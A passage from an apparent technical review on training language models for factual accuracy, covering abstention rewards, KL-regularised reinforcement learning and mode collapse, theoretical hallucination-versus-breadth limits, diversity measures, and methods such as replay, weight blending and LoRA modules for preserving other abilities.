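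Long reasoning can also get in the way of recall. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, traced wrong answers by two small Qwen models back to the step that went wrong. In nearly 70 percent of the cases with hallucinations, the model misstated a fact that it got right when asked about it separately. They added a reward for steps that agree with the model's other attempts at the same problem, which improved average scores by 1.8 percent over ordinary reinforcement learning. Checking for agreement can catch these slips without outside evidence, but not errors that the model makes every time.

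None of these recall experiments rewarded abstention, and Wei and colleagues found that an accuracy-only reward eliminates it. Wang and colleagues gave a small reward for declining to answer, and their results suggest that a single reward can improve both recall and abstention. With Qwen3-4B, correct answers on TriviaQA rose from 33.7 to 45.4 percent, while wrong ones fell from 65.9 to 28.9. The training questions also came from TriviaQA, so this is a weaker test of recall than the one Yang and colleagues ran. On SimpleQA, wrong answers fell from 70.6 to 13.0 percent, but correct ones also fell, from 2.7 to 1.8. A second model, MiMo-7B, learned caution first during training, with wrong answers dropping steeply within 40 steps and accuracy rising only afterwards.

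This caution depended entirely on the prompt. In a separate run, Wang and colleagues included permission to say "I don't know" in half the training prompts and none of the test prompts. The model then failed to recognise any of the unanswerable questions. The researchers recommend that developers put the permission in the system prompt, the instructions a deployed model receives before every conversation.

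## Why training for truth can narrow what a model writes

Most prompts have more than one acceptable answer, and a model can become more accurate while giving fewer of them. Suppose a model asked to name a French composer gives a dozen different correct answers but occasionally names an Italian. Training could eliminate the wrong answers and keep all dozen correct ones, or it could leave the model naming only Debussy. The model stops making mistakes either way, so its accuracy score is the same. In theory, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty preserves the dozen answers, but in practice training often shifts the model towards giving just one.

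### The ideal result of a reward with a KL penalty

Let *p*₀(*y*) be the probability of an answer *y* before training, *q*(*y*) its probability afterwards and *r*(*y*) its reward. Training tries to maximise

*J*(*q*) = Σ *q*(*y*) *r*(*y*) − β Σ *q*(*y*) log [*q*(*y*) / *p*₀(*y*)].

The first sum is the average reward, and the second is the KL divergence between the new and old probabilities. The best *q* has the form already given for the binary reward,

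*p*\*(*y*) = *p*₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the number that makes these probabilities add up to one. To see why it is the best, solve it for the reward, which gives *r*(*y*) = β log [*p*\*(*y*) / *p*₀(*y*)] + β log *Z*. Putting this into the first formula leaves

*J*(*q*) = β log *Z* − β Σ *q*(*y*) log [*q*(*y*) / *p*\*(*y*)].

Only the last sum depends on *q*. It is another KL divergence, so it is never negative and equals zero only when *q* = *p*\*, which is where *J* is highest. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a similar short proof.

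Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this has the same form as Bayes' rule. The old probabilities are the prior, exp(*r*/β) is the evidence, and the trained model is the posterior. A smaller β treats the reward as stronger evidence. If the reward is always 0 or 1, then as β approaches zero the ideal model approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the original model with every zero-reward answer removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled.

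Consider a model that gives true answer A 30 percent of the time, true answer B 10 percent, a false answer 40 percent and "I don't know" 20 percent. The false answer earns a reward of 0, the other three earn 1, and β is 0.5. Training multiplies the probabilities of the three rewarded answers by e², or about 7.4, leaves the false answer's probability unchanged, and then rescales all four so they sum to 1.

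| Answer | Before | After, β = 0.5 | After, β near 0 | After, β = 0.5, if "I don't know" earns 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer A | 30% | 46% | 50% | 62% |
| True answer B | 10% | 15% | 17% | 21% |
| False answer | 40% | 8% | 0% | 11% |
| "I don't know" | 20% | 31% | 33% | 6% |

A remains three times as likely as B in every column, so the model has lost none of its variety among true answers. Silence becomes more likely along with the true answers, as it does under the binary reward, but becomes less likely if it earns no reward.

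Unequal rewards change the ratio. If a grader gives A a score of 0.9 and B a score of 0.6, A becomes 3 × exp(0.3/0.5), or about 5.5, times as likely as B. At a β of 0.1, it becomes about 60 times as likely. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) stresses this exponential effect. At a β of 0.001, which some developers use, a difference of 0.01 in reward multiplies the ratio by about 22,000. A grader that scores formal wording slightly higher could then almost eliminate informal answers, even though the KL penalty is working as designed.

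Equal rewards avoid this problem, but they can't make a narrow model broader. GX-Chen and colleagues note that when two correct answers earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the original model, whatever the value of β. They propose giving higher rewards to good answers that the original model rarely gives. In the example, B would need an extra reward of 0.5 × log 3, or about 0.55, to become as likely as A.

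The formula applies to each prompt separately. If every continuation of a request for a bedtime story earns the same reward, the ideal model tells bedtime stories as it did before, even if its answers to trivia questions have changed a lot. But suppose the grader treats a talking pig as a factual error and gives such stories 0, while realistic ones earn 1. With a β of 0.5, training makes realistic stories 7.4 times as likely as before, relative to stories with talking pigs. Ideal training therefore preserves fiction only if the grader can tell it apart from false factual claims.

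### Why real training narrows further

In practice, training uses small groups of sampled answers, not the probabilities of all possible answers. With a probability of 10 percent, answer B is missing from 43 percent of groups of eight. An answer with a probability of 1 percent is missing from 92 percent of them.

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) explains how this sampling reduces variety. Since A appears three times as often as B, it receives more of the updates that reward correct answers, which makes it appear even more often in the next group. On average, each update increases the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's in proportion to the difference between the two probabilities. Once most groups no longer contain an answer, it rarely earns a reward and is unlikely to recover.

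In a small simulation by Lochab and colleagues with three correct answers, the model narrowed to one even when all answers started out equally likely, because chance gave that answer an early lead. The simulation had no KL penalty. Without one, a reward of 0 or 1 does nothing to preserve a second correct answer, since a model that always says "Debussy" gets the same reward as one that varies its correct answers.

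The penalty does not remove the sampling problem. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) derives a "selection bias" even with the penalty in place, meaning that training is more likely to reinforce correct solutions that were already common. It also describes a "reinforcement bias", in which a common solution gains more probability than a rare one. This second effect also occurs in the ideal result, where A gains 16 points and B gains 5 while their ratio stays the same.

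A network may also be unable to represent the ideal result. Dymetman illustrates this with strings of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A string is valid if its first and last symbols match, which is true of nine of the 27 possible strings. The original model produced a valid string about 35 percent of the time. The model in training chose the last symbol based only on the middle one, so it could not check whether the first and last matched. The easiest way for it to produce a valid string was to repeat one symbol throughout.

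| β | What the trained model wrote |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000 in 37% of cases, the rest spread over many strings |
| 0.2 | 000, 111 or 222 in 97% of cases |
| 0.1 | 000 in 97% of cases |
| 0.01 | 000 in 99.6% of cases |

The same limited model could have come much closer to the filtered model's variety, but then only about 39 percent of its strings would have been valid, and at a small β the reward outweighs everything else. Large networks have fewer such limits, but Dymetman also observed collapse at small β in a model that could represent the ideal result, because training moved the model away from that result.

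The right β also depends on how accurate the model already is. To make 90 percent of answers valid, the ideal formula requires a β of 0.23 if 10 percent are valid at the start and 0.45 if half are. A developer who copies β from another project could therefore push the model toward valid answers much more or less strongly than intended.

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that, on planning tasks, the variety of outputs kept falling throughout training without a KL penalty. The penalty preserved some variety but lowered accuracy on the training tasks. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards less variety to the goal of maximising average reward itself, and the penalty only counteracts that pressure. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that an explicit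 penalty often changes little compared with stopping once the model has moved a given distance from its starting point, so when to stop may matter as much as the penalty.

Narrowing can also spread from one prompt to another, which the ideal formula rules out. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) tracked how many different answers a model gave to each question during training. As the model settled on answers to the questions it had solved, it also gave fewer different answers to the unsolved ones, where it had no correct answer to settle on. All prompts share the same weights, so training a model to commit to one answer on some prompts can make it do the same on others. The experiment does not show whether this effect extends from trivia to bedtime stories, which are much less alike than two reasoning problems.

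### Whether a model has to choose between truth and variety

These losses come from how developers train models. A separate line of theory asks whether any learner could produce everything valid and nothing false.

The bound on errors about birthdays that appear only once goes back to *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023). The bound applies to any fact that follows no rule, such as "Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday". Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if the claims it generates with a given probability occur about that often in natural text. Such a model must write about new lunches as often as people do, even though its training data doesn't show which ones took place.

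With a probability of at least 99 percent over the choice of training data, their simplest bound is

hallucination rate ≥ *M* − miscalibration − 300 × *F*/*H* − 7/√*n*.

*M* is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of documents *n*. *F* is the number of true facts of this kind, and *H* is the number of possible false ones. The last two terms are usually small, so a calibrated model's hallucination rate should be close to *M* or higher, as with the birthdays.

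The proof assumes that the training data contain no errors and at most one such fact per document, that the model writes without a prompt, and that unseen claims are on average equally likely to be true. The proof does not cover sums, which follow rules, or the titles of well-known articles, which appear many times in the data. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the bound can become uninformative when the training set is much larger than the number of unseen claims, unless one also assumes that no unseen fact is much more probable than the others.

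A model can also be calibrated in the sense that answers it calls 80 percent certain are right 80 percent of the time. Under the bound, such a model can still decline every question it is unsure about. Kalai and colleagues later extended the bound to cover prompts and "I don't know" answers. If 20 percent of birthdays appear only once in the training data, a model that never errs must be miscalibrated by roughly 20 points or more. It must write fewer unverifiable claims than people do, which is the intended effect of truth-oriented fine-tuning. OpenAI found a related shift in GPT-4, whose probabilities on a multiple-choice exam matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards.

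The theory addresses variety through a game that Kleinberg and Mullainathan introduced in 2024. An opponent picks a language, here meaning an infinite set of valid strings, from a known list of candidates and reveals its strings one at a time. The learner must eventually produce only new valid strings. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that an algorithm can always do this. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) explains that their algorithm succeeds by moving to smaller and smaller sets, so it may end up producing only a small part of the language.

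A simple example shows why a learner might narrow its output to avoid errors. Suppose that all even numbers are valid, and that either all odd numbers are valid or only those up to some unknown limit. After seeing every odd number up to 99, the learner can't determine whether 101 is valid, and no number of further examples will prove that there is no limit. It can avoid errors by producing only even numbers, but if there is no limit, it leaves out infinitely many valid numbers.

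Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) proved in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that this dilemma is widespread. By their definitions, a generator hallucinates if it gives any invalid string a nonzero probability, and it suffers mode collapse if it can't produce every valid string it has not yet seen. No generator that writes token by token can avoid both when examples alone can't eventually identify the language, as with the odd numbers. Most interesting collections of languages meet this condition. Even if a generator may omit a finite number of valid strings, it still can't avoid both problems if it eventually settles on a fixed set of outputs.

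These definitions are much stricter than ordinary usage. Standard language models give every string a nonzero probability, so under these definitions they always hallucinate and never suffer mode collapse. The theorem shows that a model can't completely avoid both problems, but it doesn't show that cutting errors from one in ten to one in a thousand must reduce variety.

Later work shows how much depends on the definition of breadth:

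- *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) found the conflict under every formal definition that researchers had considered by then.
- *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) proved that a generator can eventually avoid all errors and still cover a positive fraction of the language.
- *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) found the exact limit in the worst case, which is half the density of the examples shown.
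- *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) measured breadth locally and found that, for some collections, every generator that stops making errors must leave arbitrarily large regions of the language almost empty.

A model that always abstained would be valid but have no breadth. A model that abstains selectively loses breadth only on facts it did not know, and few users would miss its guesses about obscure people's birthdays.

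What counts as valid also depends on the prompt. The range of correct birthdays is narrow and hard to learn, while almost any coherent story is valid when a prompt asks for one. A model could therefore be cautious about birthdays and inventive in stories without contradicting any of these theorems. Kalavasis and colleagues also proved that the conflict disappears if the learner sees invalid strings labelled as such. In the example, one label marking 101 as invalid would show that there is a limit. A fact-checker that marks a model's errors during training supplies such labels, but only for the errors it samples and catches.

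### How researchers measure variety

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. Its formula is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, which gives 0 bits if one answer is certain and 2 bits if four are equally likely. In the example with answers A and B, entropy falls from 1.85 to 1.75 bits at a β of 0.5 because errors become less likely. The two true answers keep their ratio, so the entropy of A and B alone stays at 0.81 bits. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) distinguishes this harmless reduction from a loss of variety among correct responses.

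Pass@*k* is the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. Suppose one model always solves half of the problems and never the rest, while another solves each problem one time in five. On a single attempt they score 50 and 20 percent. With 64 attempts the first still scores 50 percent, but the second scores almost 100. Pass@*k* works only for tasks with checkable answers, and varied attempts raise the score only if they solve more problems.

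Researchers often measure variety in open-ended writing by counting repeated phrases. DIST-N, for example, multiplies the shares of two-, three- and four-word sequences that are distinct. In "The cat sat the cat sat", three of the five two-word sequences are distinct, as are three of the four three-word sequences and all three four-word sequences, so the score is 0.6 × 0.75 × 1 = 0.45. When computed on one story at a time, DIST-N can miss a lack of variety between stories, because a model that tells the same well-written story every time gets a high score.

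### Loss of variety after general post-training

In an early systematic comparison, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that reinforcement learning from human preferences reduced the variety of a model's outputs much more than supervised fine-tuning did. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) still treats this loss of variety as a common result of reinforcement learning, in which responses remain good but become repetitive.

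Most of the recent measurements of this narrowing come from mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Dymetman, like Lochab and colleagues, reviews studies in which training raised a model's accuracy when it had one attempt at each problem but lowered it when it had many. In some cases, the trained model solved fewer problems over many attempts than the original model did, so it had lost solutions it could once find.

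To test whether this loss was necessary, Lochab and colleagues changed training to give a larger share of the credit to correct answers the model seldom produced. They tried this on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and five sets of mathematics problems. Accuracy on one attempt stayed competitive with ordinary training. With 64 attempts per problem, the share of problems solved in AIME 2024, a hard competition, rose by up to 10 percentage points, and the variety of equations in correct solutions rose by up to 45 percent. Ordinary training had therefore narrowed the models more than was necessary for accuracy.

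These results bear on truth-oriented fine-tuning because a checker that gives 1 for a correct proof creates the same incentives as one that gives 1 for a biography without errors. But some concentration is desirable for factual questions, which often have only one right answer. In the recall experiments by Yang, Zang and colleagues, training mainly made the right answer more likely to come up first, which helps someone who asks only once.

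General post-training also differs from factuality training in what it rewards. A model that learns from people's preferences may become repetitive because the judges like a certain tone, whether or not its claims are true. That loss of variety shouldn't be attributed to training for accuracy. Conversely, the steady quality scores that Chen, Asai and colleagues found with a binary factuality reward don't measure how many different answers a model would give.

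### Tests of hallucination reduction and creativity

Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, compared three ways of reducing hallucination without changing a model's weights:

- Chain of Verification: the model drafts a response, writes and answers questions that check it, and then revises it.
- DoLa: software subtracts the predictions of an early layer from those of a late one, to favour what the later layers add.
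- Retrieval: the model receives relevant documents along with the prompt.

They tested Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on programming problems, where creativity meant using techniques absent from a set of human solutions. They also tested three of the smaller models on stories that had to satisfy up to 39 constraints and measured variety with DIST-N. The table shows relative changes from each model's normal score.

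| Method | Unusual techniques in programs | Variety of phrases in stories |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Verification | up to 12.5% higher for the smallest Llama, 2 to 4% for two others | 5 to 8% higher for Llama, about 2% for Mistral |
| DoLa | mostly 0.5 to 2.5% lower | 2 to 8% lower |
| Retrieval | between 5% lower and 3% higher | not tested |

Most of these changes are small, but they go in both directions, which is evidence against a general rule that fewer hallucinations mean less creativity. Asking a model to question its draft may lead it to consider alternatives. DoLa may suppress them, because Banerjee and colleagues used probes and found that early layers were the most closely linked to creative solutions. When they amplified the layers most linked to creativity and weakened the least linked, Llama and Qwen models became more creative without getting worse at solving the problems.

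In *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026) found a more direct conflict inside two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. To find the parts of each model that mattered most for writing creative stories, they replaced the output of one attention head, or a quarter of one feed-forward network, with its average value and measured how far the stories' creativity scores fell. They then disabled the ten parts with the largest effect, one at a time, while the model answered trivia and search questions. Disabling several of them improved factual accuracy by far more than disabling randomly chosen parts usually did. The other parts did not have this effect, so the overlap between creativity and error is partial.

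Glazer and colleagues also built a creativity direction for steering. They asked for stories containing three given words, such as "petrol", "diesel" and "pump". One prompt asked for an unusual story that was not about filling a car at a petrol station, and the other for a straightforward one. The direction was the difference between the average hidden states of the two sets of stories. Steering towards creativity made stories more surprising and trivia answers less accurate, and steering the other way did the reverse. The cosine similarity between the creativity direction and one that separated wrong trivia answers from right ones was 0.74 in Qwen and 0.69 in Llama.

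Part of this effect may come from the prompts. The creative prompts included an instruction to avoid the obvious, and the obvious answer to a trivia question is usually correct. The measure of surprise was the average difference in meaning between consecutive sentences, so an incoherent story could also score well. The cosine similarities are also hard to interpret. In Qwen, a direction separating positive from negative film reviews had a cosine similarity of −0.46 with the creativity direction, although the two should be unrelated.

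The study is strong evidence against making a model truthful by pushing every hidden state away from error whatever the task. Ackerman's honesty tuning works much like this. The study is weaker evidence against training whose effect can depend on the prompt. Glazer and colleagues conclude that the conflict is built into current models, but they also suggest separating creative and factual modes, for example by context. A model that used its creative components for stories and suppressed them for trivia would be consistent with their measurements.

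In *Neural Diversity Regularizes Hallucinations in Language Models*, Chakrabarti and Balachundhar (2025) ran several parallel versions of a small Qwen model's computation and trained them to differ from one another. Scores on hallucination tests improved by 14.6 percent on average. The "diversity" in the title refers to differences between hidden states rather than variety in what the model writes, and the combined model might still give the same answer every time.

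None of these three experiments tested whether a model could still imitate other writers. The story tests come closest, but a model could write many surprising stories in the same voice. A test of imitation would have to prompt the model to write as particular people, including ill-informed and dishonest ones, and check whether the text matches each writer's style and contains the errors that writer would make.

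## Training for truth while keeping other abilities

Training for truth changes weights that the model also uses for stories, imitation and code. Developers can try to limit the damage to these abilities by rewarding good writing only when the facts are right. They can also restrict how far the model moves from its earlier state, or train truthfulness as a separate mode.

### Rewarding good writing only when it is accurate

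In *HARPO*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models to be both faithful and creative. They count a summary or answer as faithful if it contains only what a supplied document supports, so the method concerns how a model uses sources rather than what it can recall. The training set contained 2,217 summarisation tasks, 1,452 questions and 3,000 requests for creative writing.

A judge model with 4 billion parameters supplies the reward. It was trained on texts in which people had marked the unsupported passages, and on pairs of creative texts with one marked as better. If the judge flags nothing, it gives the text 1 point plus a score for writing quality. Otherwise, the score is minus the flagged share of the text, so a summary with a tenth of its length flagged gets −0.1.

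A simpler method averages the two scores. If writing scores run from 0 to 1, averaging also ranks every clean text above every flagged one, but the margin can be tiny. A brilliant summary with one unsupported word gets just under 0.5 and a dull, clean one gets 0.5, compared with about 0 and 1 under the conditional reward. Averaging also rewards style among flawed texts. If all eight summaries in a group contain errors, it can favour the best written, while the conditional reward favours the one with the smallest share of errors.

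HARPO also changes the mix of tasks during training. At step *t* of *T*, the share of creative prompts is

0.9 × cos(π*t*/2*T*) + 0.05,

which is 95 percent at the start, 69 percent halfway through and 5 percent at the end. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B. The last two columns are scores on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, where higher is better.

| Training | Hallucinated summaries | Hallucinated answers | Creative writing | General requests |
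|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.34% | 3.29% | 16.95 | 11.16 |
| Hallucination reward only | 0.72% | 0.98% | 9.74 | 5.29 |
| Writing reward only | 24.31% | 2.66% | 43.35 | 11.45 |
| Average of both rewards | 3.73% | 0.90% | 28.83 | 5.63 |
| Conditional reward, constant mix of tasks | 4.09% | 1.17% | 23.65 | – |
| Conditional reward, factual tasks first | 9.64% | 1.72% | 34.30 | – |
| HARPO (conditional reward, creative tasks first) | 1.08% | 1.02% | 27.54 | 12.35 |

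Training only to reduce hallucination made the summaries faithful, but it shortened the model's responses, cut its creative-writing score by over 40 percent and cut its general score by more than half. Training only on writing more than tripled the share of hallucinated summaries. HARPO was almost as faithful as the model trained only to reduce hallucination, with 9 hallucinated summaries out of 831 compared with 6, and it wrote much better than the original model. Averaging the rewards gave slightly better writing than HARPO, but over three times as many hallucinated summaries and less than half the general score.

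Much of HARPO's advantage comes from the schedule. With a constant mix of tasks, training with the conditional reward led to more hallucinated summaries than averaging did. When factual tasks came first, the model hallucinated more often in summaries after training than before, though less often in answers. The tasks at the end of training seem to have the most influence, so further training on other tasks might undo some of the benefit. HARPO also improved all four scores for the four other Qwen models that Yu and colleagues tried, though the smallest gain in creative writing was only from 2.33 to 2.66.

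Weaknesses in the measurements make these results less certain. The same judge supplied the reward and measured the hallucination rates. On human-labelled summaries, it caught only 61 percent of those with hallucinations, so the true rates are probably higher, and training may have favoured errors that the judge misses. The judge had also learned its writing preferences from Arena-Hard, the benchmark used to test writing. Yu and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

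The writing score is based on single responses, so it does not show whether the model's responses remained varied. The condition's effect on fiction is also unclear, because fiction usually has no source document. If the judge counts invention as unsupported text, the reward discourages invention.

### Replaying earlier material

A reward affects tasks outside the training set only indirectly. To protect those, developers can mix some of the model's earlier training data into the new data. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, tested this on models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on twelve kinds of text, including emails, legal texts and mathematics problems, with 0 to 5 percent of pretraining data mixed in. Forgetting was the rise in the average next-token penalty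 on pretraining text, which closely followed

rise = *A* × *D*^β / [(1 + *Bp*) × *N*]^α + *E*.

*D* is the number of fine-tuning tokens, *N* the number of parameters and *p* the share of replayed data. The other constants depend on the kind of text. Replay therefore reduces forgetting in the same way as a larger model would. For scientific papers, *B* is 544 and α is 0.74, so a replay share of 1 percent acts like making the model 6.4 times as large, which cuts the first term to about a quarter. For mathematics problems, which differ more from ordinary web text, the same share cuts the term to less than a twentieth. Replay hardly reduced performance on the new text.

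However, an average over web text can hide a large drop in the model's ability to predict one kind of author. Suppose astrologers wrote one token in a thousand, and training raises the penalty on their writing by 1, which means the model gives each of their words about a third of its former probability. This raises the average penalty by only 0.001.

Replay could also bring back errors, because the old data contain the superstitions that truth training is meant to suppress. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows in a simplified model that imitation training with replay preserves old behaviour in proportion to the share of old samples, so with 1 percent replay the model would behave in the old way 1 percent of the time. Bethune and colleagues got much better retention, probably because real text contains clues to its source. A model can use these clues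 to predict a horoscope as before and still answer questions differently. A bare question about broken mirrors contains few such clues, so the old and new answers would compete.

In reinforcement learning, developers can keep training a model on its own earlier correct solutions. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) found that a model can forget parts of the task it is practising. For each problem, they compared the model's current success rate with its best rate so far. Qwen3-8B's success rate on competition mathematics problems rose by an average of 28.2 points to its peak on each problem, but had fallen an average of 17.5 points from that peak by the end of training. They then stored correct solutions and kept training the model to imitate them, giving this imitation a small weight and favouring problems the model seldom solved.

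| Qwen3-8B on mathematics | Points lost again | Solved on one attempt | Solved within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 17.5 | 34.4% | 68.8% |
| With replayed successes | 4.5 | 41.3% | 75.5% |

Replay raised the share of problems solved within 64 attempts in all eight combinations of model and task, while accuracy on a single attempt stayed similar or rose. It therefore also counteracts the narrowing in which rare correct answers disappear from the sampled groups. A truth-oriented version could store rare but accurate answers, and perhaps good stories written by the original model, but Shen and colleagues tested replay only on logic, mathematics, arithmetic puzzles and programming.

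They also trained models to imitate the same set of successful solutions in two orders. In all six comparisons, models trained on the solutions in the order reinforcement learning had produced them forgot more than models trained on them shuffled. As in HARPO, what a model retained depended on the order of the training data as well as its content.

### Learning from the model's own samples

Reinforcement learning often preserves a model's other skills better than imitation does, even without replay. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for each method. They then tested it on six older benchmarks, including general knowledge, programming and TruthfulQA. When the two methods reached the same accuracy on the new task, the model trained by reinforcement learning had kept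 more of its earlier performance, even without a KL penalty.

Suppose a model asked for a French composer answers Debussy 40 percent of the time, Ravel 20 percent and an Italian 40 percent. Reinforcement learning works with answers the model already gives, and ideally it removes the Italian and leaves Debussy at 67 percent and Ravel at 33. Training the model to imitate a dataset in which the answer is always Ravel also makes it fully accurate, but changes its probabilities much more. The KL divergence of the new probabilities from the old ones is log(1/0.6), or 0.51, with reinforcement learning and log(1/0.2), or 1.61, with imitation. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1 reaches the accurate model closest to the original by this measure.

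In experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, a model forgot more the further its outputs on the new task moved from the original model's. KL divergence, which measures this shift, explained 71 percent of the variation in forgetting in language models and 96 percent in a toy problem with images of digits. In the toy problem, measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34 to 58 percent. The researchers could also calculate which correct labels would change the toy model's outputs least. Training the model to imitate those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so imitation is not harmful in itself.

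*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found larger differences in models with up to 8 billion parameters. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points. The imitated answers came from a 70-billion-parameter model and were all correct.

| New task | Imitation: gain on task | Imitation: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement learning: gain on task | Reinforcement learning: loss elsewhere |
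|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on MMLU by imitation lowered its score on other tasks by 14.6 points, while reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.2. The other tasks included two safety tests, so part of the loss may reflect a change in what the model refuses. A negative loss means the score rose slightly.

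Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most of these experiments, so the protection came mainly from training on the model's own current answers. Training on correct answers collected once from the original model did not protect it well. When Chen and colleagues collected new correct answers before each pass through the data, simply training the model to imitate them caused little or no forgetting. This method takes less compute than full reinforcement learning, and it would suit truth training because a fact-checker can select the accurate answers.

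KL divergence predicts forgetting less reliably than the toy problem suggests. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), larger divergence correlated with more forgetting when models learned facts from one dataset, but on a second dataset it often correlated with less forgetting of how to follow instructions. Each correlation is based on only six trained models.

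*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) identifies a more basic problem with the usual KL penalty. The penalty applies only to prompts from the current task, so it can prevent forgetting only if those prompts are close enough to the old ones. A penalty on trivia questions, for example, may do little to preserve the ability to write bedtime stories. The paper proves that keeping the new model close to the old one on texts the old model wrote limits how much performance on the old task can fall. For truth training, this suggests having the original model write stories and imitations and applying the penalty to those as well.

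None of these benchmarks measures variety, which reinforcement learning can still reduce, so avoiding imitation solves only part of the problem.

### Averaging the old and new weights

A developer can also wait until training is over and then blend the trained model with its earlier version. In the simplest form, each weight becomes

(1 − λ) × old weight + λ × new weight,

so a λ of 0.5 is halfway between the two models. This requires no further training. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, blended base models with their post-trained versions, mostly with a variant of this formula that follows a curve instead of a straight line.

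Post-training made the models overconfident. For Gemma-3-12B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy on a hard knowledge exam rose from 2 to 53 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 42.4 to 39.8 percent. Blending the base and post-trained models reduced the gap and sometimes made the result more accurate than either one. On GPQA, a blend of 70 percent post-trained and 30 percent base Llama-3.1-8B scored 33.0 percent, compared with 31.5 for the base model and 29.1 for the post-trained one. The blend's confidence gap was 6.5 points, compared with 32 for the post-trained model.

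Blending is one of the few containment methods with any evidence on variety. On NoveltyBench, which measures how many distinct and useful answers a model gives to one prompt, some blends of Gemma-3-12B were highly useful and gave more varied answers than the post-trained model. SimBench tests how well a model predicts the spread of answers in a human population, and a model that can do this has retained some of the variety among the many authors it learned from. The best blend scored 20.4 on SimBench, compared with 7.7 for the base model and 18.2 for the post-trained one.

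But the formula treats useful and harmful changes alike. Toxic output increased as Hu and colleagues moved the blend towards the base model. Blending after truth training might bring back superstitions in the same way, but Hu and colleagues did not test models trained for factual accuracy.

### Add-on modules

Another approach is to freeze the original weights and train a small set of additional ones. The most common method of this kind, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers and thin matrices of width 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

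Training fewer parameters reduces forgetting but does not prevent it. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) describes the remaining loss of accuracy on earlier tasks as a critical problem. When models learned an invented vocabulary in *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026), LoRA harmed their predictions on Wikipedia text less than full fine-tuning did, but the harm was still substantial in some models. Training only the vectors for the new words caused no such harm. LoRA may forget less partly because it learns less. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) describes a dispute between one study that found LoRA learns less than full fine-tuning and another that found it learns as much if enough layers have LoRA modules.

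A module's main advantage is that switching it off restores the original model exactly. *Split Personality Training* (2026) uses this to add an honest persona. The original model answers first, with the module off. The software then switches the module on, and the persona writes a review that marks the answer as a pass or a fail. The software deletes the review before the conversation continues, so it cannot influence later answers. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) similarly trains a module to estimate the model's confidence in its answer, and keeps the original weights frozen so that the model retains its abilities.

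This protection ends when the module is on. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), researchers trained modules to detect hallucinations and then left them on while the model wrote. In a few examples, the model made fewer specific claims and admitted uncertainty more often. In one, it still gave a wrong answer but added that it could not confirm the answer. This caution is useful in an encyclopedia article but would weaken fiction in which a character needs to speak with confidence.

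Someone or something also has to decide when to switch the module. Suppose a user asks what Galileo's opponents would have said about the moons of Jupiter and whether they were right. The model would have to imitate mistaken people and then judge their claims correctly, so the module would need to switch partway through the reply.

### Asking for a level of factuality

Developers can train a model to respond to a setting in the prompt instead of switching between two sets of weights. In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral-7B this way to write short biographies. The prompt asked for information about a person and ended with an instruction to include only what the model considered, for example, 90 percent certain.

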